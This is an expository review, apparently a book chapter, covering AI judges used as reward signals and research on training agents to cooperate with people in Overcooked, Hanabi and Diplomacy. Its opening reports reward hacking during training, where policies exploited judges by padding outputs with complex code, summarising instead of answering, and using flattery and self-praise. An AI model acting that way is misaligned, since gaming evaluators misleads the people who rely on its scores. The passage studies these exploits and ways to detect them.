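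Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a judge. They had the policy write answers with the checklist in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the checklist. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the checklist without being shown it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's score kept rising well after that.

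Some exploits are cruder. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent in training learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to accept wrong results. Once this was noticed, an extra check on style stopped it. Viswanathan and colleagues noticed early on that their policy sometimes wrote an overview of a reply instead of the reply itself, so they added a requirement to every checklist that the reply address the request directly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other exploits that researchers have seen, including flattery and self-praise.

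### Consistent raters with shared errors

The best argument for AI raters is that they are consistent and can test every reply the policy writes against a dozen criteria, while human raters see only a small sample. In AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 with a single prompt gave a verdict that differed from its own majority verdict 10% of the time, compared with 35% for the crowdworkers.

Among the AI-generated labels, the more consistent ones produced a better policy. To imitate human variability, Dubois and colleagues used all 13 annotators for training and reversed a quarter of their labels at random. People preferred the resulting policy's answers to a reference model's 43% of the time, slightly less than the 44% for the policy before this training. The figure was 50% with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt and 55% with labels from crowdworkers, who were much less consistent than GPT-4.

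An agreement rate can hide the reason for such a gap. Two raters might both match the majority view on 75% of pairs. The first makes random mistakes, which mostly cancel out. The second is wrong whenever one reply contains an impressive but false citation, which happens in a quarter of the pairs. Training on more of the second rater's labels only makes the reward model favor false citations more reliably.

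Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because their errors overlap. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, measured a ρ of 0.36 among 21 combinations of model and prompt, which makes them worth about 2.6 votes. With that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/ρ, or 2.8. The panel still did better than any single judge. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a new family helps more than adding a new prompt.

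In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. This overlap may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

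Human raters share errors too, as they did when a robot hand only seemed to grasp an object. But if a policy finds a loophole in a reward model as training continues, new human comparisons can expose it, which is how Christiano's team kept its agents from exploiting such loopholes. New labels from an AI judge don't help if the judge misses the same loophole as the reward model trained on its labels.

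### What people still decide

Constitutional AI removed human labels about harm, but people still chose the principles. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these in a fairly ad hoc way, and recommend that a wider group revise them. The AI judge that reasoned step by step was Anthropic's helpful assistant, which had been trained on human comparisons, so earlier raters' preferences could also influence its judgments.

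Researchers also still use human judgement to test the models. Crowdworkers made more than 18,000 comparisons to evaluate the models in the Constitutional AI study, and Lee and colleagues relied on people for their final results. Lee and colleagues think carefully trained human experts should remain the standard in fields such as medicine and law.

Developers can also use human labels only to decide when to trust an AI judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a method called Trust or Escalate, which accepts a verdict if the judge's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the case on. Developers set the threshold using human-labelled examples, so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate. The guarantee holds for cases similar to those examples, but a policy soon produces different ones during training.

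## Carroll et al. 2019: training a partner against imitated human play

An agent that works alongside someone needs a partner to practise with. In 2019, the usual way to train an agent for a two-player game was *self-play*, in which it practises with copies of itself. Programs trained in this and similar ways had beaten experts at Go and Dota without practising against people. Carroll and colleagues argued that self-play would work much less well for cooperation, and tested this in a cooking game, first with partners that imitated human play and then with real people.

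Researchers in human-robot interaction had studied planning around imperfect people for years, as a conference reviewer told Carroll and colleagues. The paper added a comparison with self-play and other deep reinforcement learning methods, which treated the partner as another copy of the agent.

### Why a wrong belief costs more in cooperation

Carroll and colleagues explain the argument with two small game trees. In both, the agent chooses left or right, and then the person chooses left or right.

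In the first game, the two players are opponents. The agent assumes the person will always make the move that is worst for the agent. It goes right, where it expects 3 points, but the person makes a mistake and the agent gets 7.

In the second game, both players receive the same reward. The agent goes left because the best outcome on that side is worth 8 and it expects the person to choose it. The person makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

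A simple inequality covers both cases. Write u(a, h) for the agent's reward when it takes action a and the person answers with h. For any answer the person might give,

$$\min_{h'} u(a,h')\;\le\;u(a,h)\;\le\;\max_{h'} u(a,h')$$

Self-play in a competitive game tends towards the strategy with the highest minimum reward. The agent plans for its opponent's most damaging response, so any other response can only raise its reward, which is why a program can do well against people it has never met. Self-play in a cooperative game has no such guarantee, because the agent plans for its partner's best response, and an unexpected one can only lower its reward.

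A model of the person helps the agent estimate how likely the good answer is. Suppose going right in the cooperative game scores 4 points (a made-up number) whatever the person does. Going left scores 8 if the person answers well and 1 otherwise, so if the person answers well with probability p, it scores 1 + 7p on average. That is more than 4 only if p is above 3/7, or about 43%. An agent that believes its partner is perfect takes p to be 1 and always goes left.

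Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. In the card game Hanabi, players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from their partners. Some agents that trained together learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play. A person would think these hints were about colour.

Mixed teams of people and AI agents had already done well at Dota and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these teams may have won through the agents' individual skill, without much coordination.

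### Five kitchens

For their test, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players control cooks in a small grid kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. At each time step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay still or "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves whatever is in front of the cook. Both players can see the whole kitchen.

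The five kitchens pose different problems. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, later measured how well self-play agents work with unfamiliar partners. They trained ten agents for each kitchen and scored every agent with a copy of itself and with the other nine. Pairing agents that did not train together is called *cross-play*.

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Score with itself | Score in cross-play |
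|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoiding collisions in a small space | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | Agreeing which way to walk round a loop | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter is quicker than carrying them round | 163 | 59 |

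In the first two kitchens, separately trained agents work together almost perfectly. Working with a person there can still be hard, because these agents are all skilled and play in similar ways. Carroll and colleagues describe a moment in Asymmetric Advantages when one soup is ready and another pot still needs an onion. The person is better placed to add the onion and the agent to deliver the soup, but the person seems about to fetch a dish. An agent that expects perfect play assumes the person will turn round to get the onion, so it keeps walking towards a dish.

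Overcooked has since become a standard test. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that over 700 papers use it to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

### One clone for training and one for testing

Carroll and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and recorded pairs of them playing for about 1,200 steps at a time. They threw out games that stopped early or scored less than roughly what one person could score alone. This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, all from pairs who had cooperated reasonably well.

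They then split the games at random into two halves and used behaviour cloning to train a model of a player on each half. The paper calls the first model BC and the second the *proxy human*, but here they are called the training clone and the test clone. The agent practised only with the training clone and was scored with the test clone, so it couldn't earn a high score just by learning the training clone's quirks.

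Each clone was a small network with two layers of 64 units. Because there were so few recordings, each clone received 64 hand-designed features instead of the full picture of the kitchen. These included the direction and distance to the other player, to the nearest onion and to the nearest pot with a finished soup. The researchers trained five versions of each clone and picked one by hand, making sure the test clone scored slightly higher than the training clone. They reasoned that an imitation usually plays a little worse than the person it copies.

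The clones sometimes repeated one action forever, a fault typical of imitation. For example, two clones might keep walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone act at random once it had stood in the same place for three steps. As far as they could tell, the rule had little other effect.

A separate agent then trained in each kitchen, with the training clone as part of its environment. The agents learned by PPO, the algorithm that Stiennon's team used for summaries. They earned small extra rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and these rewards shrank to zero during training.

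Agents that trained with a competent clone from the start often never learned to cook, because the clone earned the points without them. The researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually switched to the clone. In Cramped Room, the first 500,000 steps were all self-play, and the share of self-play then fell steadily, reaching zero at 3 million steps. Forced Coordination didn't need this change because an agent that does nothing there earns no points.

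### Results with the test clone

Carroll and colleagues compared the clone-trained agent with four others, all playing 400-step games with the test clone:

- A self-play agent.
- An agent from *population-based training*, in which three agents train with one another and a copy of the best one, with slightly altered training settings, regularly replaces the worst. This might be expected to make an agent more flexible.
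- An imitation agent, which was simply the training clone playing in the agent's place.
- A reference agent that had trained with the test clone itself, and so had a perfect model of its partner.

The self-play and population agents scored very well with their usual partners but far worse with the test clone, where they struggled even to match the imitation agent. The clone-trained agent did better with the test clone than the self-play and population agents, and came closer to the reference agent.

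The reference agent rules out a simple explanation, that any team with a mediocre cook will score less. For a self-play agent, the drop in score has two parts:

$$\text{self}-\text{clone}=(\text{self}-\text{reference})+(\text{reference}-\text{clone})$$

Here "self" is the self-play agent's score with a copy of itself, "clone" is its score with the test clone, and "reference" is the reference agent's score with the test clone. The first bracket is what the team loses because the test clone plays worse than a trained agent. The second is what the team loses because the self-play agent coordinates poorly with the test clone, and this loss was large.

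In Asymmetric Advantages, with the cooks in one of the two starting positions, a team that included the test clone oddly outscored a team of two trained agents. Carroll and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning had trouble learning the job on the clone's side of the kitchen.

This test was fairly easy for the clone-trained agent because both clones had the same design and learned from similar games, and neither could adapt its play. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the training clone was probably closer to the test clone than to a real person.

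### Sixty people

Carroll et al. next recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five kitchens with only one kind of agent: self-play, population-trained or clone-trained. In three kitchens, people scored higher with the clone-trained agent than with either of the others. In the remaining two, they scored about as high with it as with the better of the other agents. In some cases, people scored significantly higher with the clone-trained agent than pairs of people had scored together.

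An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between agents with the variation among games, gave F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01. The clone-trained agent did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained one (p < .01). Its advantage was smaller than it had been with the test clone.

The result also depends somewhat on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games that were either broken or uncooperative. In the uncooperative ones, people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers suspect that these players, who knew their partner was an AI, were testing what would make it fail. With every game included, the effect was weaker (F(2,250) = 4.10), and the lead over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06). The paper again reports p < .01 for the overall effect, but an F of 4.10 corresponds to a p of about .018.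 Removing the uncooperative games makes sense for measuring cooperation, but users of a real product will also test its limits.

Two reviewers questioned Carroll and colleagues' evidence on individual kitchens. One pointed out that the error bars in the reviewed version were clearly separated in only two kitchens. The other worried that people played the kitchens in a fixed order and could improve from one to the next. The order was the same for all three agents, so it can't easily explain why one agent did better overall, but it makes comparisons between kitchens less reliable.

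### People adapt and the clone does not

Carroll and colleagues think the advantage shrank because people worked out how to play with the self-play agents. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population agents always carried a finished soup to the counter by the same route, even with someone standing in the way. People noticed this and moved, but the test clone couldn't learn during a game, so it kept getting in the way.

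The clone-trained agent gained less from human flexibility because people had less to adjust to. It also had no chance to learn that a partner might adjust, because its training clone always followed the same rule.

The researchers also report other differences in how the agents played, as impressions rather than measurements. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually played as if everyone would walk round the loop in one direction for a given job, and kept colliding with people until they gave way. The clone-trained agent kept to the shorter route when fetching soup, but tended to follow the person's choice when carrying onions. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for its soup while the person filled the bottom one, whereas the clone-trained agent used both pots.

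The recordings of these games also show that self-play models people poorly. Carroll and colleagues checked how much probability each policy gave to the actions people actually took. The clones predicted people fairly well, while the self-play and population agents often gave high probability to actions people didn't take. The comparison understated those agents' errors, because the researchers treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, which capped the penalty for a confident mistake.

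Human flexibility may not explain the whole difference between the two tests. After the study with people, the researchers improved the training settings and updated the simulation results, but they didn't repeat the study. The agents people played with were therefore slightly different from those in the final simulations.

### Weak clones and a planner that looped

The results of training with a clone depend on how good the clone is. Most clones playing with copies of themselves scored about as much as an average person in three kitchens, but much less in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. According to Carroll and colleagues, agents trained with clones did worse in those two kitchens because they learned to expect a partner unlike any real person. Forced Coordination also had the fewest recorded games, with 12.

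A bad model hurt performance most when the agent relied on it completely. Carroll and colleagues also tested planners, which search for the best sequence of actions instead of learning a policy. The search took so much computation that they could run it in only two kitchens, for 100 steps at a time.

The first planner assumed that its partner would play perfectly. It worked out the best plan for both cooks, took one step, then planned again based on what its partner had done. Paired with a copy of itself, it outscored the self-play agents, but its score fell drastically with the test clone. Much of the drop seemed to come from planning for a partner that moved without delay, when the clone, like people, moved much more slowly.

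A second planner used a model of its partner. It did well when that model was the test clone itself. When the model was the training clone, the team often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing.

Suppose, for example, that the planner predicts its partner will step out of a doorway, so it walks forward. The partner stays put, and neither cook moves. The kitchen looks the same, so the planner makes the same prediction and the partner makes the same choice. An occasional random move would break the loop, but the researchers had made every player deterministic because planning for random moves would have taken too much computation. The agent trained by reinforcement learning also had a slightly wrong model, but it had practised with a clone that acted partly at random, and it still did well.

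### How far a clone can serve as a test

Many researchers now test agents with models that imitate human players, but Carroll's models have clear limits in this role. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, examined how players shared the work in three of the kitchens. In the human recordings, one player's share of the cooking and delivering varied widely from game to game, and the models' games covered only a narrow part of that range.

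This can hide differences between agents. In Counter Circuit, Yu and colleagues' agent scored about 107 with the clones and a rival agent scored about 110. With real people, Yu and colleagues' agent did significantly better.

The quality of a clone also depends on who builds it. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that its Overcooked clones stood still most of the time, and notes that using clones makes results harder to compare.

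An average score can miss rare failures even when the test partners are good. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, wrote tests for unusual situations in which the right move is obvious. For example, if the partner stops moving, the agent should take over the partner's jobs. None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning passed more than 65% of the tests. Agents that trained with clones passed more tests if their practice games started from situations in human recordings, but their average score with new models of people did not rise.

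Knott and colleagues also found that agents did better on both measures after training with 20 clones instead of one, even though all 20 had learned from the same recordings and differed only in their random starting points.

In Hanabi, clones lose the less common human habits. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) calculated how often a played card would fail if hints carried only their literal meaning. Experienced players fail less often than that because they share conventions. A clone trained on 1,700 human games handled the most common convention well. When it played its newest card straight after a hint about that card's colour, its failure rate was 60 percentage points below the calculated rate.

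Experienced players also use colour hints about one card to tell their partner to play a different one. Their failure rate in those situations was 61 points below the prediction. The clone's was about 6 points above it, which could be chance. Such plays made up only about 1% of the games the clone had learned from. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the clone, because two copies of it scored zero in every game, so the researchers had to pair it with an AI agent that rarely used such hints. Clones of AI players kept more of the original conventions when they learned from more games, so a clone trained on many more human games might keep the rare ones too.

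*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), a set of Hanabi tests with cloned partners, found that plain clones follow human conventions closely but play poorly in unfamiliar situations. Its test partners therefore start as clones and improve through self-play, while constrained to stay close to human play.

### Does the partner have to resemble a person?

Carroll and colleagues raise another possible explanation for their results. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with a clone encounters a wider range of situations. That variety alone might make the agent a better partner, whether or not the clone resembles a person.

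They doubt this for two reasons. First, population-based training should also make an agent more robust, yet it failed in the same way as self-play. This is weak evidence, since the population had only three agents and all of them trained together. The second and better reason comes from the planners. A planner works out a new plan in each situation, so it can't fail merely because a situation is unfamiliar. The planner that expected a perfect partner still did badly with the test clone, and giving it the right model of its partner fixed the problem. So a wrong belief about the partner can by itself seriously harm a planner's performance, but this doesn't show how much of the self-play agents' trouble had the same cause.

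Carroll and colleagues accepted that reinforcement learning over a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance. They proposed training a single agent to work in any kitchen, which might push self-play towards more general ways of cooperating that are closer to how people cooperate. The rival explanation, that agents fail because they meet unfamiliar situations, has since gained support. Gessler and colleagues traced most of the failures between separately trained Overcooked agents to such situations.

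## Whether good partners need human data

Carroll's 2019 experiment left open whether training with a clone helps because the clone resembles people or just because it creates varied situations. Developers could do without human recordings if variety matters most. But if the resemblance matters more, agents that never see human play should cooperate badly with people, however varied their training. Since 2021, several groups have trained agents with varied partners or in varied kitchens and then had people play with them.

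### Partners from saved checkpoints

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, began with two ways in which partners differ. They follow different conventions. When two cooks meet head-on, for example, each can step to their own left or each to their own right, and either works if both do the same. Partners also differ in skill. The method, Fictitious Co-Play, provides both kinds of variety without any recordings of people:

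1. Train 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random starting weights. They never meet, so they can settle on different conventions.
2. Save copies of each agent during training and keep three: the untrained agent, the copy that earns about half the final reward, and the finished agent. This gives 96 partners at three levels of skill, with no extra training.
3. Freeze these partners and train a new agent, which plays each game with a partner picked at random.

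The partners are frozen, so the new agent has to adjust to them. Its network keeps a memory of the game so far, which it can use to infer what kind of partner it has.

Including the earlier, less skilled copies in training more than doubled the new agent's score with a clone of human players. The team delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with finished partners. Once the earlier copies were included, varying the partners' network designs did not improve the score further. The copies may help partly because people stand still much more than trained agents do, and an agent that has trained only with experts has never encountered this.

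Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with agents from every training method. One had trained with a clone, as in Carroll's 2019 experiment. People delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with any other (p < .001). They also preferred it as a partner, though only narrowly over the clone-trained agent (p = .047). The clone-trained agent outscored the self-play agent.

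This is good evidence that an agent can cooperate well without a model of people. It is weaker evidence that varied partners work better than human data, because the study compared 96 partners with a single clone. That clone learned from half the data in five recorded games per kitchen, less than half as many games as Carroll and colleagues had. The new method also relied on some human data, because Strouse and colleagues used a clone of human players to decide how many partners to include and which agents to test with people.

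### Many kitchens

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) kept self-play and varied the environment instead. They started with a small game in which two players, red and blue, have to reach different green squares. A pair trained by self-play might learn that red always goes up and blue always goes down. If that red player is then matched with a blue player from a pair that learned the opposite, both go to the same square.

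No such habit works if the players and squares start in new places every game. A self-play agent trained this way scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 0.955 for a perfect player. But varying the environment didn't remove the problem completely. When Jha and colleagues added a second pair of target squares, which doubled the number of good conventions from two to four, the score fell to 0.40. Fictitious Co-Play did worse, at 0.25.

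For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens by placing the pots, onions, plates and serving counters at random within the walls of the five standard kitchens. The agent trained through self-play for three billion steps and never saw the standard arrangements. In 100 new kitchens, agents that had trained in only one kitchen scored nothing. The researchers think that such agents learn sequences like "walk to the third cell from the left and interact", while an agent that trains in many kitchens has to learn that onions go in pots and soups go to the counter.

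Eighty people played in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, the two hardest standard kitchens. They scored higher with the multi-kitchen agent than with a Fictitious Co-Play agent, even though only the Fictitious Co-Play agent had trained in the kitchen where they were playing. They scored higher still with an agent that had also trained in that kitchen, using E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner's actions partly random and trains a network to predict them. But people rated the multi-kitchen agents as the better partners, and the original version of the multi-kitchen agent collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to a person who plays badly can lower the score.

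Combining varied kitchens with varied partners was difficult at first. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's partly random partners to multi-kitchen training, the average score of separately trained agents paired together in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspect the combination needs larger networks and longer training.

Zhang and colleagues got the combination to work in 2026. They trained six self-play agents across many kitchens, kept early, middle and late copies of each, and trained a new agent with these partners, again across many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the kitchen, by minimising

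$$L_{\text{pred}}=-\log p(s_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)$$

where z_t is the network's summary of the game so far and a_t is the agent's own action. The next state also depends on the partner's action, so the agent can't predict the state well without predicting its partner. When the researchers removed this task, scores between separately trained agents fell.

In the human study, 73 people each played with six agents in one of the same two kitchens. On average, they scored highest with the new agent, which had never trained in either kitchen. They also found it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

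This result makes the two explanations harder to separate. The agent had trained on no human data, but it predicted people's movements better than chance. It also seemed to judge its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it had an onion and a choice of two pots. With a weak AI partner, it tended to fill the pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup got made. With a strong partner, it put the onion in the nearer pot and relied on the partner to help finish that soup. Variety may work partly by teaching the agent to model its partner.

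Neither of the human studies with multi-kitchen agents included an agent trained on human data. These studies show how well people can do with an agent trained without it, but not how much human data would have helped.

### Partners with other goals

Different starting weights don't guarantee different partners, because all of them are still trying to maximise the same score. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, make partners differ by penalising each for entering certain states. In its simplest form, the partner's reward is

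$$\tilde r=r-\alpha\,\mathbf 1[s_{t+1}\in \tilde S]$$

where S̃ is the set of blocked states, α is the size of the penalty, and the last term is 1 if the partner enters a blocked state and 0 otherwise. The partner has to find another way to do the task, much as if someone had put an obstacle in the kitchen.

The test used a game where four agents have to reach four different goals. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals, so agents that haven't trained together easily clash. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with separately trained ones. With separately trained agents, Fictitious Co-Play scored 236 and state blocking scored 957.

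People may also care about something other than the score. Yu and colleagues designed a kitchen where players can make onion or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are further away. All the Fictitious Co-Play partners learned to make onion soup. When the agent that trained with them was paired with a partner making tomato soup, it ignored the partner and spoiled the soup by adding onions.

Their method gives each partner a hidden reward:

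$$R_w(s,a,a_H)=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s,a,a_H)$$

Each φ_k records an event, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the weights w_k are random. The partner maximises this hidden reward while the agent it trains with maximises the game's score. Suppose a partner gets 20 points for any soup but loses 5 for each onion it uses, and onion soup takes 30 steps while tomato soup takes 45 (made-up figures). A soup with three onions earns the partner 5 points, or 0.17 per step, while a tomato soup earns it 20, or 0.44 per step. The partner therefore makes tomato soup, even though this lowers the game score.

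Yu and colleagues keep the partners whose behaviour differs most, add an equal number that pursue the normal score, and train the final agent with this mixture. They prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward would produce it. But the proof doesn't cover people who adapt to their partner, and in practice the designer chooses the list of events. The method needs no human recordings, but it relies on the designer's ideas about what people might care about.

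With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the new agent scored 278 and the best of the other agents scored 23. The researchers then tested the agents with 60 volunteers across five kitchens. In the tomato kitchen, the new agent correctly added a tomato to a partly filled pot 1.4 times per game on average, which the other agents never did. When people made onion soup, it scored about as well as the others. In a kitchen with three pots and several kinds of order, people scored 383 with the new agent and at most 324 with any other. None of the agents used human data in training.

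### A generative model of partners

A list of partners, however long, is still a list. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, train a model that can produce new partners. Their method, GAMMA, uses a variational autoencoder, which has two networks. The encoder reads a recorded game τ and describes the player's style with 16 numbers, z. The decoder uses z and the game so far to predict the player's next action. Training maximises

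$$\mathbb E_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\Big[\sum_t\log p(a_t\mid z,\tau_{<t})\Big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the descriptions close to a standard bell curve, so 16 numbers drawn at random from it should also describe a plausible player. A new agent then trains with a freshly drawn partner in every game.

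The recordings can come from simulated players, people or both. To combine them, Liang and colleagues train the model on simulated games and then adjust it using a few dozen human games. They also average the descriptions of the human players and draw new partners from a bell curve centred on that average.

The researchers mapped the styles of simulated and human players in two dimensions to see how well different partners cover human play. Neither the simulated population nor a clone of human players covered the full range of human styles. The map is only a rough guide because reducing 16 dimensions to two can distort distances. The paper also gives no figure for the share of human play covered.

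The scores with real players are more informative. Eighty people played in Counter Circuit and in Multi-strategy Counter, a harder version with onions and tomatoes. The table gives the average scores with six of the nine agents. The "entropy population" is a version of Fictitious Co-Play that rewards the partners for behaving differently from one another.

| Training partners | Human data | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
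|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | No | 26 | 34 |
| Entropy population | No | 76 | 64 |
| GAMMA, from the entropy population | No | 81 | 88 |
| Clone of human players | Yes | 54 | 85 |
| GAMMA, from human games only | Yes | 60 | 78 |
| GAMMA, from the entropy population and human games | Yes | 91 | 93 |

The fairest test of human data compares two agents whose training partners GAMMA generated from the entropy population, one with human games added and one without. Adding the human games raised the score by 10 points in Counter Circuit, well beyond the margin of error, and by 5 points in Multi-strategy Counter, which could be chance. The choice of simulated population made a much bigger difference. Without human data, scores in Counter Circuit ranged from 26 to 81.

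A generative model can't compensate for a strategy missing from its training games. In Multi-strategy Counter, another simulated population never used tomatoes. People scored only 27 with an agent trained directly on that population, and 35 with one trained on partners that GAMMA produced from it.

The poor result for Fictitious Co-Play contradicts Strouse's study, where it beat clone-trained agents. Liang's version used 24 partners instead of 96 and trained the final agent for 100 million steps instead of a billion. The number of partners probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because in Strouse's tests with a clone, starting from 8 self-play agents instead of 32 lowered deliveries only from 10.6 to 9.1. The clones also differed, since Liang's were trained on more human games. So neither study settles whether varied simulated partners or clones are better in general.

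Better imitation might also produce clones that reproduce a wider range of human play. Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, use a language model that can interpret images to describe recorded behaviour in words. Their clone learns to generate similar descriptions as it plays and to act on them. In Overcooked, it scored higher than other imitation methods when paired with models of human players.

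### Do clones and people rank agents alike?

Four of these studies tested agents with both clones and people.

| Study and kitchen | Result with clones | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues, five kitchens | Fictitious Co-Play first; clone-trained agent ahead of self-play | Same |
| Yu and colleagues, Asymmetric Advantages | Agent trained with hidden preferences slightly ahead | About equal |
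| Yu and colleagues, Counter Circuit | Agent trained with hidden preferences level with the best rival | Agent trained with hidden preferences ahead |
| Liang and colleagues, Counter Circuit | GAMMA with human data level with the clone-trained agent | GAMMA far ahead (91 against 54) |
| Zhang and colleagues, five kitchens with clones and two with people | Agent trained with varied kitchens and partners first | Same |

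Testing with clones identified the best agent in two of the studies but was less reliable when good agents performed similarly. It can also favour agents that trained with similar clones, which Liang and colleagues give as the reason for the tie in Counter Circuit. They therefore used people instead of clones to judge clone-trained agents.

Tests with other AI agents can also mislead. In Jha's study, the multi-kitchen agent did better than E3T when each played with separately trained agents of its own kind, but people scored higher with E3T.

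### Winning while staying close to human play

Human data can also constrain the agent itself. Researchers at Meta did this for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over Europe. Players write their orders in secret, and an army often needs another player's support to advance, so an agent has to anticipate whom the others will help. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) trained agents by self-play without human data. One was superhuman at a two-player version, but in the seven-player game the agent's strategy was incompatible with agents that had learned from human games.

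Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, reward the agent for winning but charge it for departing from a clone of human players:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[u(a)]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_H)$$

Here u(a) is the expected score of a move given the other players' likely moves, and π̂_H is the cloned policy. The penalty has the same form as the one Stiennon's team used for summaries, so the best policy again weights each move's probability under the clone, this time by exp(u/λ).

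Suppose the clone chooses move A 80% of the time, B 19% and C 1%, and the moves have expected scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.65. With λ at 0.1, the best policy chooses A 59% of the time, B 38% and C 3%. It plays the better moves more often than people do, but still plays much like a person. With λ at 0.01, it chooses C 89% of the time. If C depends on support from a neighbour who has hardly ever seen the move, the estimate of 0.65 may be badly wrong.

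During training, the simulated opponents follow the same rule, with various values of λ. They are therefore stronger than plain clones but still resemble people. Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of their agent in a 200-game tournament without messaging, alongside 62 people. Both versions averaged more points than every other participant who played more than two games, and an Elo rating model ranked them first and third. Cicero, a related Meta agent that also negotiates in English, scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an online league.

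Diplomacy suits this approach because many thousands of human games are recorded online. Most tasks that people might share with a robot have no such archive.

### Cooperative policies written by language models

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave a *coding agent*, a language model with tools for writing and running programs, a description of a game and up to two hours to write a policy as code. They asked for a policy that would cooperate with independently written partners, and used no recordings of human play or population of partners. The agent could test its drafts only by having them play with copies of themselves or with other policies it had written. It had no access to the internet or the game's source code. The finished program played without further help from the language model.

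They tested this on Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game in which players see only part of the kitchen. On one layout, policies from separate runs of GPT-6 Astra scored 191 together. Separately trained self-play agents scored 36 together, but 172 with their own copies. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 112. On one of the layouts that require partners to agree on a convention during the game, Astra's policies scored 155 together and self-play agents scored −81.

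Policies written by language models from different companies worked well together, so compatibility doesn't require the same network to write them all. A shared network may still help policies from separate runs of one model work together, an advantage that self-play agents lack because they start from different random weights. Compatibility also depended on the instructions. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for the highest possible score in self-play, the more capable models wrote policies that relied more on private conventions, and the gap between scores with copies and with unfamiliar partners grew.

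In the card game Hanabi, a partner's conventions are harder to guess. The researchers gave some coding agents a written guide to the basic H-group conventions, which many human players use. They then paired the policies with a program that the Hanabi community wrote to follow these conventions, and with the human-trained bots from the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. The maximum score is 25.

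| Agent | With its own copy | With human-trained bots | With the convention program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning (no human data) | 24.1 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no guide | 19.7 | 17.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with guide | 21.5 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no guide | 20.6 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with guide | 21.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
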